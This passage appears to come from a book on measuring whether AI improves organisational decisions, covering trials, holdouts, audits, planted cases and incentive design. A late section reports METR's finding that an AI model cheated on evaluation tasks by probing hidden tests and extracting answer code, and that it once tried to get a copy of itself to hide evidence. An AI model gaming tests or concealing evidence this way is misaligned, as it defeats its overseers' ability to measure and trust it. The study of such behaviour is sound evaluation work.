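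*The Cybernetic Teammate* comes closer to the decisions managers make. In this experiment, 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product problems, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Independent evaluators rated the proposals, and individuals with AI scored about as well as pairs without it. AI improved the ideas people came up with more than their ability to pick the best one. But the ratings are opinions of proposals, and a well-written proposal can impress evaluators even if the product would sell poorly.

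Cancer screening illustrates how to choose an outcome that is hard to game. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists in the usual way. Radiologists can raise the number of cancers they detect by calling back more women, and some of the extra cancers may grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The number of interval cancers, which come to light between one screening and the next, is a better measure. A woman usually notices a symptom and another doctor makes the diagnosis, so the radiologists who read her mammogram can't keep the case out of the count.

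Suppose, as an invented example, that each group has 50,000 women, and readers detect 250 cancers without AI and 300 with it. If there are 90 interval cancers without AI and 60 with it, AI probably helped readers find tumours that would soon have caused symptoms. If there are 90 in both groups, many of the 50 extra detections may not have helped the women. Readers could also reduce interval cancers by calling back nearly everyone, so the trial has to count false alarms too.

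### How to game a trial

A supplier with a contract at stake can bias a randomised trial without touching the random draw, for example by steering the trial towards the work its system does best. Managers at the retail platform chose the seven uses of AI that looked most promising. That was a sensible business decision, but it means the results don't describe AI's effect on the company's work in general. Participants can also bias a trial against AI, as METR's software developers did when they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The remedy is to enter every case of an agreed type in the trial before anyone knows which group it will join.

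Assigning AI assistance by odd or even case number is easy to administer but easy to predict. A clerk who knew that even-numbered files got the AI recommendation could hold back an awkward file until an odd number came up. There is no sign that anyone did this in Dane County, but a random draw after the clerk has registered the file would prevent it.

AI assistance can also leak into the control group. A claims handler who isn't supposed to use the insurer's AI system on a claim may paste the letter into a chatbot on her phone. If that happens on 30 per cent of the control claims and the chatbot helps as much as the insurer's system, a true effect of 5 percentage points will look like 3.5. A judge who saw a man's risk score in March may also remember it when the police arrest him again in June, even if the new case is in the control group. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a later bail trial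 in four Utah counties in which researchers assigned defendants instead of cases, so each person stayed in the same group for every arrest.

When handlers ignore the AI system on some claims, it is safer to compare the groups as the computer assigned them, and adjust afterwards, than to drop those claims. Dropping them undoes the randomisation, because handlers may ignore the system on the hardest claims. If handlers open the recommendation on 80 per cent of the claims that have one, and errors fall by 2 points overall, the effect on the claims where they opened it is 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5 points. This assumes that an unopened recommendation changes nothing.

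The same caution applies to court results, since AI advice may change which claims the handlers settle. The board should compare the cost of all claims assigned to each group, including those that never reached court.

A supplier can also game a trial by choosing when to stop it. Suppose an AI system has no effect. If the supplier waits until the planned end of the trial, it has a 2.5 per cent chance of a statistically significant result in its favour. If it checks the figures at ten evenly spaced points and stops the first time they are significant, the chance is nearly 10 per cent. The supplier can also run many trials and publish only the favourable ones. Twenty pilots of a system with no effect have about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one significant success, and the customers in the other pilots may never compare results.

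People also behave differently when they know somebody is watching. A supplier may send its best engineers to the pilot, and handlers who hope to keep the AI system may take extra care over the claims they handle with it. Handlers who fear for their jobs may take less care over those claims. Handlers can't be blinded to the assignment, because they can see whether the screen shows a recommendation.

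### Registration and outside analysis

Public registration deals with several of these problems. Before the trial starts, the researchers publish what they will measure, how many cases they will include, when they will stop and how they will analyse the results. Anyone can then see whether they changed the plan or failed to report the results.

In a trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register randomised trials, researchers planned to have managers evaluate the acquisition of a company using web search, ChatGPT or Aristotle, an AI system that Bocconi University developed. In October 2025 the main outcomes were the quality of each manager's written reasoning, as rated by experts who did not know which tool she had used, and her own estimate of the chance of success. In April 2026, 17 days before the planned start, the researchers dropped the experts' ratings as a main outcome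 and added the Brier score of the managers' forecasts, based on whether the acquired business meets seven goals that its board had set.

This change was legitimate because it was made before the trial started, and the trial now measures an event rather than an opinion. Making the change after the results were in would have been a reason to distrust the trial. The registry keeps dated copies of both versions, so readers can check when the change was made.

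Also, nobody can calculate the new outcome before the last quarter of 2028, when the AI systems in the trial will be long out of date. And all 400 or so managers are judging the same acquisition. Like the experiment in which executives forecast Nvidia's share price, the trial is much better at showing how AI changes people's forecasts than at showing whether it improves them.

Registration doesn't help much if the people who analyse the data want a particular answer. Two of the researchers who studied the retail platform had worked as its consultants during the project, and a third was its employee. They disclosed these ties, which don't make their results wrong. An insurer that pays for a trial could avoid this conflict by having someone with no stake in the contract hold the random list, receive the outcomes directly from the courts or the reviewers, and run the registered analysis. Publishing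 the data, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did, also helps because sceptics can then repeat the calculation.

### A permanent holdout

A trial measures the effect of one version of an AI system at one time, while everyone is taking extra care. An organisation can keep measuring by maintaining a holdout, a randomly chosen set of cases that staff always decide without AI. After a year or two, the extra care wears off both with and without AI. The organisation can also use the holdout to check whether a software update has made decisions worse.

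If AI helps, random assignment means some cases get worse decisions because they are handled without it. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 difficult claims a year, and an outside reviewer would find errors in 25 per cent of them if they were decided without AI and 20 per cent if they were decided with it.

| Share of claims in the holdout | Smallest effect the insurer has an 80% chance of detecting in a year | Extra errors a year |
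|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5 points | 25 |
| 20% | 3.0 points | 100 |
| 50% | 2.3 points | 250 |

A holdout of 20 per cent gives most of the precision of an even split, with less than half the extra errors. An insurer could hold out only 5 per cent and pool four years of results, which would lower the smallest detectable effect to about 2.7 points. But it would be averaging over several versions of the AI system and might miss a recent decline.

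A holdout is fairly resistant to gaming as long as the board uses it only to learn whether the AI helps. If the director's bonus depends on the gap between AI-assisted claims and the holdout, she can widen the gap by neglecting the holdout. She might give those claims to trainees or leave them until Friday afternoon. The board should therefore judge her on the quality of all her decisions and not tie her pay to the gap. It should also monitor the holdout's error rate, since a sudden rise would suggest neglect.

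The measured effect of AI can also rise without anyone gaming it. Handlers who use AI on 95 per cent of their claims may lose the habit of reading a policy closely, and will then do worse on the other 5 per cent than they did before the insurer bought the system. The holdout would still show what would happen if the AI system failed tomorrow. But it would overstate AI's effect as defined here, because handlers at an insurer that had never bought the system would still be used to reading policies closely. A small team that never uses AI would give a better comparison, if the insurer can find people willing to join it.

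### When one case affects another

Everything so far assumes that seeing AI advice on one case doesn't change what people do on the next. Raji and Liu doubt this and describe three ways it could fail. A judge who sees risk scores on only some cases may ignore them all to treat everyone alike. One who sees too many high-risk warnings may be unable to act on them all, and one who has watched the system make mistakes may stop trusting it. In all three situations, the share of cases with AI advice affects how the judge responds to it.

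Suppose a handler follows the AI system's advice only if she sees it on more than 60 per cent of her claims. A trial that shows it on half of them will find no effect, and the insurer may cancel a system that would have changed her decisions if she had seen its advice on every claim. Raji and Liu prove that this can bias a trial, but their proof depends on their models of how judges behave, and they illustrate it with simulations based on the Dane County data. They have shown that the problem is possible but haven't measured its size. Ben-Michael and colleagues kept to first arrests and cite evidence that earlier cases did not influence later ones. But a trial in which one judge saw the recommendation on half the cases can't show how that judge would decide after seeing it on every case.

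Handlers may also learn from the AI system. If it often points out that the photographs don't match the garage's invoice, they will start to check the photographs on every claim. Suppose they make errors on 10 per cent of claims before the trial, 6 per cent with AI, and 8 per cent on the control claims once they have learned from it. The measured benefit will be 2 points, when the true benefit is 4.

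Raji and Liu point to a two-level design that can reveal such effects. The insurer would first randomly assign each handler to see AI advice on 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of their claims, then randomly choose which claims come with advice. If handlers who see more advice do better on their unaided claims, they are probably learning from it. If they follow the advice more often when they see it more often, a half-and-half trial would have understated its influence.

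Randomly assigning whole branches captures more, including the time that AI frees for other work and any changes a manager makes to the way the branch runs. The start-up experiment suggests that such changes can matter more than the tool. The price is precision, because claims in one branch resemble one another. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent claims as

total claims ÷ (1 + (claims per branch − 1) × ρ)

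where ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between branches. With 40 branches, 250 claims in each and a ρ of only 0.02, the insurer's 10,000 claims are worth about 1,700. A company with three branches can't do this at all, and will have to accept a trial that may miss some of AI's effect on the organisation.

### Is it fair to withhold AI?

A doctor who believes an AI system saves lives may refuse to switch it off for half her patients. If good evidence supports her, a holdout without AI would be hard to defend. But people often believe a system helps before anyone has tested it. In Kenya the less successful owners did better in the control group, and in Dane County the formula on its own would have been harsher than the judge. Giving everyone an untested system is also an experiment on them, but it lacks a control group that would reveal any harm.

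The objection is weaker when an organisation can't give everyone AI at once. If a hospital can train only a third of its doctors to use a system this year, choosing them by lottery is at least as fair as choosing the keenest, and it produces a control group at no extra cost. The control group disappears once every doctor has been trained, so the hospital has to choose outcomes it can measure by then.

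The stakes also differ between decisions, so a bank can keep a holdout for small overdrafts more easily than a hospital can for suspected strokes. An insurer can review its holdout claims soon afterwards and correct any wrongful refusals. Where the evidence for AI is already strong, an organisation can use the previous version of the system, rather than no AI, on a random share of cases. That comparison shows whether the supplier's latest upgrade was worth buying, but it doesn't measure what AI as a whole contributes.

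## Independent checks and planted cases

A randomised trial can show that decisions made with AI differ from decisions made without it, but someone still has to judge which ones were right, and courts never rule on most refused insurance claims. An insurer can ask outsiders to decide old cases again, give the same case to several people to see whether they agree, or plant test cases whose right answers it already knows. But the checkers may have reasons to overlook errors, or may rely on the same AI advice as the people they check.

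### Deciding old cases again

In a blind re-decision, an outsider decides a case from the file as it stood on the day of the original decision. She doesn't see what the handler decided, what the AI system recommended or what happened afterwards. The insurer then counts how often her decision differs from the handler's.

This count is not the handlers' error rate, because outsiders make mistakes too. Suppose every claim should be either paid or refused, handlers get a share e of them wrong, outsiders get a share r wrong, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

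disagreement = e(1 − r) + r(1 − e)

If handlers and independent checkers are each wrong on 10 per cent of claims, they disagree on 18 per cent. If AI halves the handlers' errors to 5 per cent, disagreement drops only to 14 per cent. A board that mistook disagreement for error would overestimate the handlers' error rate and think it had fallen by about a fifth, when it had halved.

The insurer can correct for this by having two outsiders decide the same files. If they are equally good, they will disagree with each other on a share 2r(1 − r) of the files, so disagreement of 18 per cent means that each is wrong on 10 per cent. The handlers' error rate is then

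e = (disagreement − r) ÷ (1 − 2r) = (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 5 per cent

The correction fails when handlers and outsiders make the same mistakes. If the whole industry misreads a policy clause, both groups will give the same wrong answer and the method will not detect the error.

A handler can also influence the result through what she puts in the file. If she leaves out the photograph that undermines her refusal, the outsider will probably refuse the claim too. For some files, the outsider should therefore get the documents directly from the customer or the garage. The insurer must not choose the files, just as it must not choose a sample of unappealed denials.

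### Measuring disagreement

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation between judgments of the same case "noise". In a noise audit, an organisation gives identical cases to many people who would normally each handle different ones. Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) excerpts an interview in which Kahneman describes 50 people at an insurance company each putting a dollar value on the same realistic case, about insuring a financial firm against fraud.

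The audit compares two people chosen at random by dividing the difference between their figures by the average of the two. If one underwriter would charge £8,000 for a policy and another £14,000, the difference is £6,000 and the average £11,000, so they differ by 55 per cent. Kahneman and colleagues audited an insurer and found a median difference of 55 per cent between underwriters and 43 per cent between claims adjusters, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. They also asked 828 senior executives how much variation to expect between experts, and the median answer was 10 per cent.

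A noise audit doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so it suits decisions whose results never become known. It can also establish a minimum error rate. If two handlers assess the same claims and disagree about whether to pay 18 per cent of them, one handler is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 9 per cent.

Agreement proves much less. Peter Attia's *How to make better decisions* explains the equation that Kahneman and his co-authors use:

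mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of the judgments around their own average. In an invented example, an insurance claim is worth £10,000. Without AI, handlers value it at £10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of £2,000. The insurer then buys an AI system that overlooks hidden damage, and the handlers' valuations average £7,000, with a standard deviation of £500. Noise has fallen by three-quarters, but the mean squared error has risen from 4 million to 9.25 million, so the typical error is now about £3,040 instead of £2,000.

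Any widely used AI system is likely to reduce disagreement, because handlers who used to form separate opinions now start from the same recommendation. Disagreement falls whether the recommendation is right or wrong, just as it would if managers told everyone to offer £7,000, so a supplier should get no credit for consistency alone.

### Cases with known answers

A planted case can detect an error that everyone shares. The insurer might take a closed claim that a court has since found to be fraudulent, change the names and dates, and put it in a handler's queue among the day's real claims. The file must contain enough evidence to recognise the fraud without knowing the court's finding, or handlers will be marked down for missing something they could not have known.

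Planted cases measure only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. They also stop working when staff recognise them. If handlers take special care over the cases they recognise, then

measured error = recognised share × error under special care + unrecognised share × ordinary error

Suppose handlers make errors on 10 per cent of ordinary claims and 2 per cent of claims they take special care over. If they recognise 60 per cent of the planted cases and take special care over those, their measured error rate is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 per cent, about half the true rate.

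Staff swap tips and tend to get better at recognising planted cases, which distorts the trend in measured error in a way that a steady recognition rate would not. If handlers recognised 20 per cent of planted cases last year and 60 per cent this year, measured error would fall from 8.4 to 5.2 per cent even if their ordinary work had not changed. The insurer can guard against this by using each planted case only once and comparing the results with blind re-decisions of real claims, which contain no planted cases for handlers to recognise.

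To find out whether handlers catch the AI system's mistakes, the insurer can attach wrong advice to some planted cases. It also needs planted cases with correct advice, because a handler who rejected every recommendation would catch all the errors. The customers should be fictitious, or somebody should intercept the decision before a letter goes out, so that no real claimant loses money because of a test. The insurer also needs a fair number of cases with wrong advice, because a small sample gives an imprecise catch rate. If handlers catch 30 of 50 wrong recommendations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 74 per cent.

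### How often people follow wrong advice

Researchers have run similar tests on clinicians, though in experiments rather than in daily work. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and disregard evidence against it.

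In 2025 a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave six written cases to 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training. They could ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, but about 70 per cent consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed children using a decision-support system that was sometimes wrong.

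| Who decided | What the researchers measured | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| AI-trained physicians | Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% (advice wrong in half the cases) |
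| Clinicians assessing autism | Correct diagnoses | 62.5% | 40.0% |

The physicians' loss looks small partly because half of the advice they received was still correct. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the groups was 14 points across all six cases. If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the physicians lost about 28 points in those cases.

These figures don't measure how often clinicians follow wrong advice in practice. The suggestions given to the radiologists were wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases, and those given to the physicians in half. A system that a hospital would buy would probably be wrong far less often. But people who see fewer errors may be less alert to them, so rarer errors could be harder to catch.

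Asking staff how much they trust the system is a poor substitute for testing whether they catch its errors. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a small experiment, made up mostly of nurses, in which participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. It contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice, whether right or wrong. Results vary so much between jobs that an insurer can't assume its staff will catch the same share of errors as a hospital's.

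Reliance also depends on how hard it is to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. An insurer that lets handlers accept advice with one click but makes them justify every override in writing should expect them to correct fewer errors. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), time pressure strengthened the influence of AI advice. More experienced participants relied on the advice less, which protects them from wrong advice but may also lead them to ignore correct advice.

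Warnings about AI error have had mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that, in an experiment where 175 students classified invented tissue samples, a warning made participants less likely to adopt an AI system's bias. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

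A more specific warning seems to help. In the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some also saw the model's usual accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The traffic light can help only if the other models don't make the same mistake. Making people decide before they see the advice has also reduced over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026).

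### Who hires the checker

An outside checker is of little use if she depends on the organisation she checks. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

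The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen half, Duflo and colleagues changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without announcing their visits.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

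Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants that had stayed under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. The auditors had also reported readings just below the limit (75 to 100 per cent of it) at 73 per cent of the plants, while the back-checks found such readings at only 19 per cent.

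Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest people. Some false reporting remained, as auditors still placed 39 per cent of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

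About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved those for extreme readings. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few very dirty plants under the old system contribute a lot to it. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11, but Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

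They can't say which of the four changes produced the effect, because they introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. They also argue that the changes depend on one another, since back-checks alone would be weak if plants could still hire auditors known for leniency.

An insurer that lets its AI supplier choose and pay the evaluator recreates the old Gujarat system. The insurer could instead choose the evaluator at random from a list, pay a fixed fee from its own budget, and have someone else repeat a fifth of the evaluator's work. If the claims department wants the AI system to look good, it should also have no part in these arrangements.

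### Checks on a timetable

Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly just for the day. American air monitoring has had the same weakness on a much larger scale. Measuring particulates every day costs about twice as much as measuring them one day in six, so many sites have followed the cheaper schedule. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has published the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on the other five days.

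The satellite detected 1.6 per cent less particulate pollution around these sites on monitored days. The gap was above 7 per cent when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had been good. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap around a six-day site disappeared when the site stopped monitoring. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so the schedule is the only plausible explanation.

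Local governments, which face penalties if a county breaks the limit, may have helped. They were 10 per cent more likely to issue a public warning about bad air on monitored days, asking people to drive less or put off other polluting activities. Each warning may have been justified, and any gaming was in choosing which days to issue them.

The EPA's inspector general later looked for the same pattern. *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reports that fine-particle pollution at sites that measured one day in three was about 9 per cent higher on the days they didn't measure. It was also 4 per cent higher when monitors meant to run daily were offline. A local agency could have switched those monitors off when it expected bad air, though heat or smoke could perhaps also have disabled them. The inspector general found no evidence of malice at any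 specific site, but recommended that the EPA restrict access to the schedule and use other measurements to look for suspicious sites. The EPA agreed to both recommendations.

An organisation also needs a rule for missing data. Zou told Resources, an environmental-policy magazine, that when a power plant's readings have gaps, the EPA's Acid Rain Program fills them with the plant's highest recent value, so that plants gain nothing by failing to measure. An insurer could count any file that a team can't produce for review as an error.

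Surprise matters because it lets a small number of checks deter people in every case. Somebody who cares only about money will misreport unless

penalty × chance of being caught > gain from misreporting

Suppose a handler gains £1,000 by misreporting a case, and auditors check 5 per cent of cases. If a check always exposes the misreport, the penalty must exceed £1,000 ÷ 0.05 = £20,000 to deter her. If the checks expose only 60 per cent of the misreports they cover, it must exceed about £33,000. If she knows which day the auditors come, she can misreport on any other day with no chance of being caught, so no penalty will deter her.

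Few employers could take £20,000 from a claims handler. If the most she can lose is £4,000, the insurer has to check more than a quarter of cases. It could also pay her well enough that she would hate to lose the job, but that works only if she might be caught. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

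### Polished reasons and AI reviewers

Many reviewers read a decision and the reasons for it instead of deciding the case from scratch. AI can now write those reasons well. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the fluent explanations that come with a language model's advice make the advice seem more credible. *Augmentation or erosion* treats this as plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified directly tested whether fluent models make automation bias worse.

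The evidence on explanations is mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and can sometimes raise trust in wrong recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. But in an experiment described in *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step, with accuracy 12.2 per cent higher than without AI. The radiologists were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when the model instead listed several possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors.

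These results fit together if explanations help when they make the answer easier to check. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that found explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, a reviewer can check in a minute whether clause 4.2 excludes flood damage, but she can't easily check a professional-sounding statement that the claim "is inconsistent with typical loss patterns".

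An insurer can measure how much the writing sways its reviewers. It takes refusals it knows to be wrong and randomly gives each reviewer either the handler's rough note or an AI-written version of the same reasons. Suppose reviewers uphold 60 per cent of the refusals with the rough note and 75 per cent with the AI-written version. The decisions are identical, so the 15-point gap is the effect of the writing.

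AI can also do the reviewing. It could read every file instead of a sample, and it has no personal ties to the claims department. But if the reviewing system is built on the same model as the system that gave the advice, the two will probably miss the same kinds of errors, so the review will add little protection.

AI reviewers can also defer to the wrong evidence. *Trusting the Tool* asks whether language models that look for security flaws in software rely too much on an automated scanner's assurances. It describes their deference as asymmetric, meaning that they didn't treat all of the scanner's evidence alike. In a pilot study, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), researchers gave false findings to AI agents that interpret medical images. The agents' deference varied with who had supposedly supplied the finding. In an earlier experiment,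 wrong advice made physicians less accurate whether or not it carried an AI label. That experiment was more cleanly designed than the test of the agents.

If this holds outside the pilot, a handler could get a bad refusal past an AI reviewer by adding that a senior colleague had approved it. There is still little evidence on AI reviewers, so an organisation that uses one should test it with planted cases too, and vary the name and rank attached to the wrong answer.

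### AI systems that game the test

The AI system being evaluated can also raise its score without doing the task. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it submitted trial solutions containing hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

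The score depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. Counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting it as success rewards the wrong skill. Excluding it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that even the lowest figure is roughly on a par with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, so a supplier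 that could choose the counting rule after the test could claim a result anywhere from respectable to exceptional.

These are only the attempts that METR detected. METR found the model's misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it was fairly overt and OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents of it. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. In one incident that OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

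METR was also less independent than the insurer's board would want its own evaluator to be. OpenAI supplied confidential information and had to approve the post. METR says that this review did not change its conclusions or tone, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. It advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

An insurer that tests an AI system should keep the answers and the scoring program where the system can't reach them. It should also decide before the test begins how to count cheating, and have somebody read a sample of successful attempts as well as failures. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment. An AI system may therefore also recognise a planted case and handle it differently from a real one, as a claims handler might. If the insurer instead re-decides a random sample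 of its real claims, the system has no test to recognise.

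## Combining signals so that they last

An insurer that wants to track over several years whether AI improves its decisions can't rely on one signal, because staff and suppliers will keep finding ways to game it. It needs several signals and rules for combining them.

The most useful rule is to let outsiders choose the cases and record the results. The claims department can then improve its figures only by changing the work or by changing what the outsiders see. Outsiders charge fees, and because they know less about the business, they will sometimes mark a sound decision as wrong. The rule fails when the outsiders depend on the unit they check, as auditors in Gujarat did when they were hired by the factories they audited. It can also fail when one outside firm draws the sample, reviews the files and stores the forecasts, because a department that wins over that firm controls every signal.

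### Signals with different weaknesses

Manheim recommends using several measures, partly because even a rough measure of neglected work reduces the pressure to drop it. But adding measures doesn't help if the same trick improves all of them, just as testing more subjects in a school doesn't help if the pupils are cheating in the tests. If an insurer combined a satisfaction survey with counts of complaints and disputes, friendlier letters could improve all three without improving its decisions. It would do better to combine an outside review of its files with a comparison of cost forecasts and garage invoices, because a trick that works on one probably won't work on the other.

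The insurer also has to decide how to combine its signals. Suppose a manager can raise the survey score by a point for £1,000 and the review score by a point for £10,000. If her bonus depends on the average of the two, she will spend everything on the survey. If the board instead requires every signal to improve, it will reject many real improvements. When each of four independent signals has an 80 per cent chance of registering a real improvement, all four will do so only 41 per cent of the time. It is usually better to investigate when the signals disagree, for example by reading the letters if the survey score rises while the review score stays flat.

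Every extra measure has a cost beyond collecting the data, because someone must work out how people could game it.

### Small rewards and thresholds

Modest stakes help because people game a measure more as its weight rises. This is why Frankel and Kartik's board did best by committing to a low weight, though a low weight also weakens the reward for real improvement. Manheim suggests limiting the pressure another way, by rewarding people for reaching a standard instead of for scoring as high as possible.

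A standard can itself become a target. Manheim cites Steven Shorrock's example of airlines, which responded to a legal limit on crews' duty hours by scheduling crews as close to it as they could. An all-or-nothing standard also gives people a reason to move results from one period to another. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe this happening in an American job-training programme set up in 1982. More than 620 local centres trained poor people for work, and a centre that beat its standard for the year received a larger budget. The main measure was the share of trainees employed on the day the centre closed their case, and the centre had some choice over when that was.

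In an invented example, a centre with a standard of 64 per cent has closed 200 cases, 130 of them for trainees with jobs, a rate of 65 per cent. Another ten trainees have finished their courses but are unemployed. Closing their cases now would lower the rate to 62 per cent and lose the centre its award, so it waits until next year. A centre with 150 successes out of 200 can close the same ten cases and still have 71 per cent, so it closes them now and starts the new year without them. Courty and Marschke found in the records that centres closed the cases of unemployed trainees sooner when the centres were either well above their standard or too far below it to reach it.

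A bonus that rises gradually up to a cap avoids most of this, since no single case changes the bonus much. People below the cap still have a reason to inflate the measure, so the bonus has to stay small.

### Leaving the weights to chance

When weights are published, people can see which measures are most worth gaming. American law schools, for example, know exactly how *U.S. News* ranks them. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, cite evidence that schools cut their full-time intake to raise students' median test scores and created jobs for their own graduates to raise employment rates.

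Ederer and colleagues model an employer who wants a balance between two tasks and an employee who alone knows which one she finds easier. Suppose a claims handler has six hours to divide between closing files and checking AI advice, and finds closing files slightly less tiring. If the insurer pays a bonus of £10 an hour for either task, she will only close files. If it instead promises to toss a coin afterwards to decide which task earns £20 an hour and which earns nothing, six hours of closing files will earn her either £120 or nothing, while three hours of each will earn her £60 whatever happens. Both choices average £60, so a handler who doesn't mind risk will still only close files, but one who dislikes risk has a reason to do both.

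When only the chosen task pays and the employee does some of each, the model gives

gap in effort between the tasks = ln λ ÷ (r × β)

where λ is how many times more burdensome she finds the harder task, r is her dislike of risk and β is the bonus rate. If the harder task is 10 per cent more burdensome, ln λ is about 0.1. If it is twice as burdensome, ln λ is about 0.7, so the gap is seven times as wide.

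Employers have to pay people more to accept uncertain weights. Ederer and colleagues show that known weights are better if the employer already knows which task the employee prefers, if the employee doesn't dislike risk enough to do both tasks, or if balance between the tasks isn't valuable enough. Uncertain weights are therefore likely to work better on handlers than on a large AI supplier, which can spread its risks over many customers.

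Random selection can also reduce the cost of checking. The insurer could announce that it may review valuations, fraud checks, coverage decisions or letters, then pick one at random each quarter. In an extension of the model, rewarding a random subset of tasks still encourages balanced effort. But with very few draws, a team could do well or badly by luck.

The employer could instead choose the weights after seeing the results. In the model this works at least as well as a coin toss, because the employer tends to pick whichever formula pays out less, so a neglected task is more likely to count. Real employees would probably call that cheating, and Manheim warns that choosing afterwards can look unfair and let those choosing favour their friends. He suggests leaving only part of the formula open, such as the weights, and giving the choice to someone who isn't directly involved. A public draw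 at the end of the year would serve the same purpose with less room for favouritism.

### Secrecy against known rules

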